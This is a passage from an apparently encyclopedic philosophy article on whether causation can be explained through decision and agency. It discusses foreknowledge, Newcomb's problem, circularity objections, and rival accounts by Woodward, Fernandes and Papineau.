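The method works best for general claims, such as that smoking causes cancer, and can go wrong with single events. In Hedden's example of the two rocks, your throw doesn't make the window any more likely to break, so the method doesn't count it as a cause, even though your rock breaks the window. Fernandes avoids this problem by giving an account of causation between types of event. If we accept Gallow's distinction between causing an event and influencing whether it happens, agent probabilities seem to be a guide to influence.

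Other causes, such as the movements of continental plates that cause earthquakes, are beyond anyone's control. Menzies and Price considered and rejected the idea that an agent could bring about an earthquake if she had the power to move the plates. They proposed instead that when we can use one event to bring about another, this is because of intrinsic, non-causal features of the situation. If a situation we can't control has similar features, we can infer that it involves causation too.

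Woodward doubted that we can describe the relevant similarity without mentioning causes. Seismologists can experiment on small models of the earth's crust, but a model may look right and still leave out a process that matters only at full scale. To know that a model resembles the crust in the right way, we seem to need to know that the same causal processes operate in both.

Price replies that Woodward faces the same problem, since he too believes in causation inside the sun and in distant galaxies, where nobody will ever intervene. Menzies and Price can use whatever principles let Woodward extend causal claims to those places, such as the principle that moving a process elsewhere in space makes no difference to it. This is a fair reply to Woodward's charge that their theory has a special problem with remote causes. But Woodward doesn't claim to explain causation in non-causal terms, so he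 can allow the similarity between remote processes and those we can intervene on to be causal. Anyone who explains causation in terms of decision still needs a non-causal description of that similarity.

### Choosing with foreknowledge

*Foreknowledge* is knowledge of a future event, caused by the event itself, such as a working crystal ball might give you. It is difficult for causal decision theory because it can make your choice good evidence about something you don't seem able to influence.

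In Price's example, God offers you a free bet on a fair coin. A winning bet on heads pays $100 and a winning bet on tails pays $50. Satan truthfully adds that in future, when you bet, the coin will land tails about 99% of the time. Going by the coin's chances, betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails $25. Given what Satan told you, heads is worth about $1 and tails about $49.50.

Lewis thought that this kind of information should override what we know about chances, so it seems he should bet on tails. But suppose you are also allowed not to bet, and Satan has told you only how the coin will land *if* you bet. Lewis's formula uses the probability of tails before we take the act into account. Price argues that this is still one half, so the formula recommends heads. Adding an option that nobody would want has changed the recommendation. Lewis called cases of foreknowledge "much more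 problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems" and set them aside.

Price's own theory has the surprising consequence that betting counts as a cause of the coin's landing tails, because tails is more likely if you bet than if you don't. Price accepts this and says something similar about Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor would be right even about players whom a random device had assigned to take one box or two. Taking one box would then make it more likely that the million is there, and so would count as a cause of its being there, even though the predictor filled the box earlier. A more realistic predictor, who relied on knowing people's characters, would do badly with random players. With such a predictor, Price agrees with causal decision theorists that you should take both boxes.

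Price's method and causal decision theory therefore sometimes lead to different choices. He allows that we could keep our usual notion of causation and deny that the choice affects the past. But he thinks we should then admit that rational choice doesn't always follow causation, and take one box anyway. The usual objection is that a winner who took one box would have had $1,000 more by taking both. Price replies that this assumes the million would still have been there.

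Price's main reason for understanding causation this way comes from Lewis's own view of chance. Lewis said that nothing deserves the name "chance" unless knowing about it could constrain our degrees of belief. Price similarly holds that nothing deserves the name "causation" unless knowing about it could guide our choices. If causal facts are facts about what a deliberating agent should treat as depending on her act, it is clear why they matter to her.

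Price and Liu draw the same analogy with chance in defending what they call subjectivism, though elsewhere they prefer the name "pragmatism". The view doesn't imply that there were no causes before there were agents. Price compares "cause" to "foreigner". Foreigners are real, but people across the border apply the word to us. Similarly, he thinks agents who experienced time in the opposite direction would disagree with us about which events are causes and which are effects.

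Other philosophers have tried to deal with foreknowledge by changing the theory of decision. Hitchcock (2016) builds on Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour's proposal to understand causal decision theory in terms of interventions. In a causal graph, we represent an intervention on smoking by deleting the arrow from the gene to smoking, so that the choice is no longer evidence about the gene. Hitchcock extends this method to decisions involving crystal balls and time travellers. He takes the causal relations in the graphs as given, so here he reasons in the usual order, from causation to decision.

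In *Decision and foreknowledge*, Gallow notes that Hitchcock's theory, like a later one by Reuben Stern, departs from orthodox causal decision theory only when the agent has foreknowledge. Gallow concludes that these cases pose no new threat to a suitable version of causal decision theory. If that is right, the cases give causal decision theorists no new reason to become subjectivists, and Price has to rely on his claim that subjectivism best explains why causation matters to our choices.

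## Is it circular to define causation through decision?

A theory that explains causation through decision is circular if its account of decision already relies on causation. Critics think agency theorists rely on it in two places. The first is the partition, which specifies the factors the agent should hold fixed, because Cartwright and Lewis both specified those factors in causal terms. The second is the act itself, because to act is to bring something about, and "bring about" looks like another way of saying "cause".

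Whether circularity is a problem depends on what we are trying to explain. People investigating what causes what can use some causal facts to discover others. Hitchcock's task is harder, because if a theory of decision is to be conceptually prior to causation, we must be able to explain the theory without mentioning causation.

### Causal terms in the partition

To find out whether smoking causes cancer, we should hold the gene fixed but not the tar that smoking leaves in the lungs. To see why, we need to know that smoking produces the tar and doesn't produce the gene, but we don't need to know whether smoking causes cancer. If we did, we would have to answer the question before we could ask it, and the circle would be vicious for any purpose. Woodward defends his own theory in the same way in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. He defines causes in terms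 of interventions and interventions in terms of causes, but we can check that something is an intervention on smoking without knowing whether smoking causes cancer. We learn about causes from experiments, so he thinks there must be some way to describe a good experiment without assuming its result.

This defence doesn't help Hitchcock. To establish that smoking leaves tar in the lungs, we would have to hold fixed other sources of tar, such as polluted air, and we would need further causal facts to recognise those sources. However far back we went, we would still be using the notion of a cause. Gijsbers and de Bruin (2014), in *How agency can solve interventionism's problem of circularity*, raise a related worry about Woodward's theory. They accept that the circularity doesn't show the theory is wrong, but think it leaves it mysterious how anyone could start acquiring causal knowledge.

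To define causation through decision, we therefore need a theory of decision whose partition we can describe without mentioning causes. According to Fernandes, Hitchcock appealed to the perspectival character of deliberation. Price (2005) also calls causal concepts "perspectival", meaning that they depend on the viewpoint of a deliberating agent. In *The practical arrow*, Price illustrates the difference this viewpoint makes. Suppose that choosing a certain kind of doughnut is a sign of a Berlin childhood. An angel who loves a woman in Berlin, but doesn't know where she grew up, could sensibly hope that she chooses that doughnut. But it would make no sense for her to choose it in order to have grown up there, even if she had forgotten where she grew up.

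We can reconstruct a partition from this idea using another of Price's distinctions. Price divides the matters an agent might think about into those she thinks she can settle, directly or indirectly, and everything else, which she treats as fixed. The fixed matters include whatever she knows, or could in principle find out, before she chooses. Price's reason is that she can't coherently treat something both as information for her decision and as something the decision will settle.

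Suppose, then, that each cell is a full description of what the agent could find out before choosing. The smoker could take a genetic test first, so she should hold the gene fixed. She could also have a scan for tar from polluted air, so she should hold that fixed too. No test today can show how much tar her future smoking will leave, so that stays open. This improves on Cartwright's rule, which excludes tar altogether because smoking produces it, and it does so without mentioning causes.

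Foreknowledge is a problem for this partition. If a crystal ball could show the smoker whether she will get cancer, she could find out before choosing, and we would have to hold it fixed. Price says that "control trumps a claim to knowledge", meaning that if she thinks she can decide whether something happens, she can't also think she knows whether it will. But then she has to know what she controls before she can work out what to hold fixed, and control seems to be a causal notion.

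### What makes a choice free?

Agent probabilities are the probabilities of someone who treats her act as a free choice. But treating an act as free may just mean assuming that it has no common cause with the outcome, in which case the partition would again be defined in terms of causes.

The ordinary meanings of "free" don't help, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry shows with a new version of the barometer case. An experimenter looks at the air pressure and then freely chooses to set the barometer to match it. With the figures used earlier, storms follow on 80% of the days when she sets it low and 5% of the days when she sets it high. Her choice is free in the sense that nobody forces her. It could also be free in the sense of having no cause and still happen to match the pressure. Either way, the barometer is an even better sign of a storm than before.

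Price (1991) suggests adding the condition that the free act must not be correlated with other causes of the barometer's reading, such as the pressure. This deals with the example, but the condition mentions causes and, as Woodward points out, has nothing to do with freedom as we usually understand it.

We can give a better reply from the experimenter's own standpoint. When she sets the barometer, she already knows the pressure. On a low-pressure day, she thinks a storm is 80% likely whichever way she sets it, so her choice gives her no evidence about the storm. Her choice is informative only to someone who can see the barometer but doesn't know the pressure. We can explain this by what she knows, without asking what caused her choice.

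This reply is weaker when something influences an agent without her knowledge, as the gene might influence the smoker. She can still treat her choice as no evidence about the gene without having any beliefs about causes, but she needs a reason to do so. If the reason is that she wants to know what smoking would bring about, the definition is circular again. We could say instead that she should ignore the evidence because she could have found out about the gene before choosing. That isn't circular, but a defender of the evidential rule can ask why she should ignore good evidence about something she hasn't in fact found out.

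### Learning what it is to act

Even if the partition doesn't mention causes, a critic can object that acting is a kind of causing. Menzies and Price defined causes by what an agent could bring about, and if we need the concept of causation to understand "bringing about", their definition is circular.

Menzies and Price replied that we can learn what it is to bring something about without first learning what a cause is. They compared causation with colour. On one familiar theory, to be red is to look red to normal observers in normal conditions. The theory would be circular if we could explain "looks red" only by talking about things that are red. But we can teach someone what "looks red" means by showing her samples until she notices how they are alike. Similarly, they argued, everyone learns early in life what it is to do one thing and thereby achieve another. They described this experience,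 without using the word "cause", as wanting some later event, believing it is more likely if we act, then acting and seeing it happen.

If Menzies and Price are right, the circle is harmless, because a learner can get the concept of causation from the experience of acting. It would be vicious if nobody could experience acting without already having that concept. Fernandes objects that Menzies and Price haven't ruled this out. We may all have direct experience of acting, but that doesn't show that the experience is independent of our causal concepts.

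Woodward complained that Menzies and Price put too much weight on conscious experience. Much of what we learn about causes is practical skill, and our brains have to be set up in certain ways before we can learn anything. Price replied that he and Menzies meant "experience" as in a job advertisement for someone with teaching experience, which requires having taught rather than having watched others teach.

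### Explaining the concept instead of defining it

Price has since turned from defining causation to explaining why creatures like us came to think and talk in causal terms, a project he calls philosophical anthropology. Theorists can use causal language in this project, as long as the people they are studying didn't need it to begin thinking and talking that way. Price imagines early humans who learn to point at a tomato and grunt "red". We might say that the tomato produces a certain visual response in them, but they don't need to know that. Similarly, he says, our ancestors had to be agents but didn't have to think of themselves as agents.

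Fernandes agrees that such an explanation can be illuminating even if it uses the concept it explains. To explain how people acquired the concept of people, for example, we may have to mention people.

Price also concedes that the appeal to direct experience doesn't answer the question of what a world must contain for there to be any causation in it. Agency is itself a special case of causation, so answering "agency" would be like saying that bricks are made from a special kind of brick. Price denies that he and Menzies were trying to answer this question, though he accepts that they were trying to analyse the concept of causation.

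The new project could help answer part of Hitchcock's question about where the theory of causation got its mathematical structure. Perhaps we have a concept with that structure because creatures who make choices need one. But this would show only that people could make decisions before they had the concept of causation. For decision to be conceptually prior to causation, a philosopher would have to be able to explain decision without mentioning causes.

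### How large is the circle?

Hausman (1997), in *Causation, Agency, and Independence*, rejects agency theories as circular, too closely tied to human beings, and too limited in scope. He argues that an "independence" theory of causation accounts for the same things without these faults. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, shows how independence could give causation a direction, using a probabilistic definition inspired by Hausman's later work. On this definition, A causes B if and only if they are correlated, everything correlated with A is also correlated with B, and something correlated with B is not correlated with A. For example, anxiety and body weight might both cause high blood pressure without being correlated with each other. Weight is then correlated with blood pressure but not with anxiety, so anxiety can cause high blood pressure but not the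 other way round.

Woodward thinks that the critics have understated how circular agency theories are. They noticed that to manipulate something is to cause it to change. But if we want to learn whether X causes Y by changing X, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry lists several further conditions that our act must meet:

- It must be the only cause of X.
- It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, as giving patients a drug does in the placebo case.
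- Nothing that affects Y by such a route may cause it. The experimenter who copies the air pressure breaks this rule.
- It must leave the other causes of Y unchanged, apart from those on the route through X.

All of these conditions mention causes, so Woodward concludes that we can't reduce causation to manipulation. He thinks a circular theory can still be informative, because it can have different implications from other theories about particular cases. On his theory, a gardener's failure to water a plant can cause its death, since watering it would have kept it alive. Some rival theories require a physical process to connect cause and effect, which implies that an omission can't be a cause.

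In *A Deliberative Approach to Causation*, Fernandes thinks that Woodward's circle is still too small to explain why causation matters to us. Woodward says that causal relations are useful because we can exploit them for control, but he explains control in terms of interventions. This doesn't help someone who wonders why she should care about interventions.

### Describing deliberation in terms of belief

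Fernandes finds a similar problem in Price's account of deliberation. Price has said that agents see their own actions as "uncaused" while deliberating, but to see an action as uncaused, an agent needs the concept of a cause. Fernandes thinks we should describe deliberation without causal concepts, even when we are describing how a choice seems to the person making it.

In a footnote, she adds that her concerns about Price's account also apply to Hitchcock's 1996 paper, but she does not say which of Hitchcock's claims she means. The criticism is serious if Hitchcock's deliberator has to think of their own choice as having no causes. If the deliberator only has to set aside certain evidence, as in the reconstruction above, they can do so without thinking about causes.

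The criticism doesn't apply equally to everything Price has written. In *The Time-Asymmetry of Causation*, Price and Weslake (2008) recommend starting from human deliberation "characterised in epistemic terms", meaning by what agents know or believe. Price's point about what an agent could find out before choosing fits this approach, but his talk of what she can control does not.

Fernandes's own account of deliberation uses only beliefs and evidence. While Tamsin is deciding whether to take her umbrella, her beliefs must leave open what she will decide, but once she decides, her decision must settle what she believes she will do. Fernandes argues that this is why we seem free to choose either option, and Tamsin doesn't need to think that her decision has no causes. Taking the umbrella counts as a cause of her staying dry only if her decision to take it is good evidence that she will stay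 dry.

The notion of evidence might itself seem to rely on causation, since we often explain why one thing is evidence for another by pointing to a cause. Fernandes replies that we can understand what it is to have good grounds for a belief without thinking about causes, even if a cause explains why the grounds are good.

She also has to explain why Tamsin's decision isn't evidence about the past in the way it can be about the future. Appealing to the decision's causes would be circular, so she starts from the fact that we have memories and other records of the past but none of the future. She argues that this is why we deliberate before we decide, and that deliberating first undermines the evidence our decisions would otherwise give us about the past.

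Fernandes claims that causal relations correspond to certain relations of evidence. She leaves open what causal relations are, and she doesn't claim that deliberation is more basic than causation. She admits that circularity would be a more pressing worry for someone who made that claim. Hitchcock's decision-theoretic causation gives decision that kind of priority, at least among our concepts. He could use her description of deliberation, but he would need a stronger defence than hers against the charge of circularity.

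### Explaining causation without agents

Papineau starts from laws of nature instead of agents. In his example, *W* is body weight, *A* is anxiety and *H* is hypertension, or high blood pressure:

$$W = e_W, \qquad A = e_A, \qquad H = aW + bA + e_H.$$

Each $e$ is a "noise term" for the small factors the equation omits, and $a$ and $b$ measure how much hypertension varies with weight and anxiety. The three noise terms are statistically independent. We could rearrange the equations so that hypertension comes first and weight depends on it, but the new noise term for weight would then combine the old ones for anxiety and hypertension. The new noise term for hypertension would also contain those, so the two new terms would not be independent.

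Papineau proposes that the causal order is the one in which the noise terms are independent. Roughly, X causes Y if X comes before Y in a chain of laws with independent noise terms. He allows that we could contrive other orderings that pass this test but don't match the real causes. He would exclude them with further conditions, such as requiring the equations to express genuine laws.

He can then explain why we should hold other causes fixed. Suppose that an outcome $R$ happens either when an act $A$ combines with some factors $X$, or when other factors $Y$ are enough without it. If the act is independent of $X$ and $Y$, then

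$$P(R \mid A) - P(R \mid \text{not-}A) = P(X) - P(X \text{ and } Y).$$

The right-hand side is the probability that $X$ is present and $Y$ is absent, in which case the act determines whether $R$ occurs. If $X$ and $Y$ are independent, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, then $R$ has a probability of 0.44 with the act and 0.2 without it. The difference, 0.24, is the probability that the act will be decisive.

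When the act is correlated with other causes of the outcome, as smoking is with the gene, the simple difference in probability is misleading. In such cases, Papineau compares the probabilities with those causes held fixed and takes a weighted average. We derived the same calculation from an agent who treats her choice as free, but Papineau explains it differently. In his view, the partition comes from the structure of causation, and agents use it because they want to know how likely they are to make a difference.

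Papineau rejects the idea that actions have a special kind of correlation with their results that we could use to define causation. He cites Hitchcock's 2018 encyclopedia entry on causal models as a clear expression of that idea. He objects that actions often share causes with their results. For example, wealthier parents are more likely to choose an expensive school, and their children also do better in exams because of their home background. If we simply compared exam results, we would overestimate how much the school helps.

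Price could reply that parents know how wealthy they are, so a parent choosing a school should compare children from similar homes. But Papineau adds that background factors can also influence our choices in ways we don't know about, and the deliberator's standpoint is least helpful in those cases.

Another of Papineau's examples, from Germund Hesslow, is also a problem for agent probabilities. Birth control pills can cause blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which can cause clots too. Suppose that half of the women who don't take the pill become pregnant, and that the risk of a clot is 3% for them and 1% for the others, or 2% on average. If the pill prevents every pregnancy but adds one percentage point to the risk of a clot, women who take it also have a 2% risk. Papineau uses cases like this against theories that identify causation with patterns of correlation. But deciding to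 take the pill doesn't change a woman's agent probability of a clot either, although the pill does cause clots. An agency theorist could reply that the decision would raise this probability for a woman who wasn't going to become pregnant anyway.

Papineau assumes that we have reason to do something to the extent that the chance of the result we want causally depends on it. Price thinks this assumption needs explaining. Papineau's calculation helps explain it, since someone who wants a result will usually care whether her act could be decisive. But it wouldn't persuade someone who takes one box in Newcomb's problem while agreeing that her choice can't affect what the boxes contain. She accepts Papineau's account of what her choice causes but denies that she should choose on that basis.
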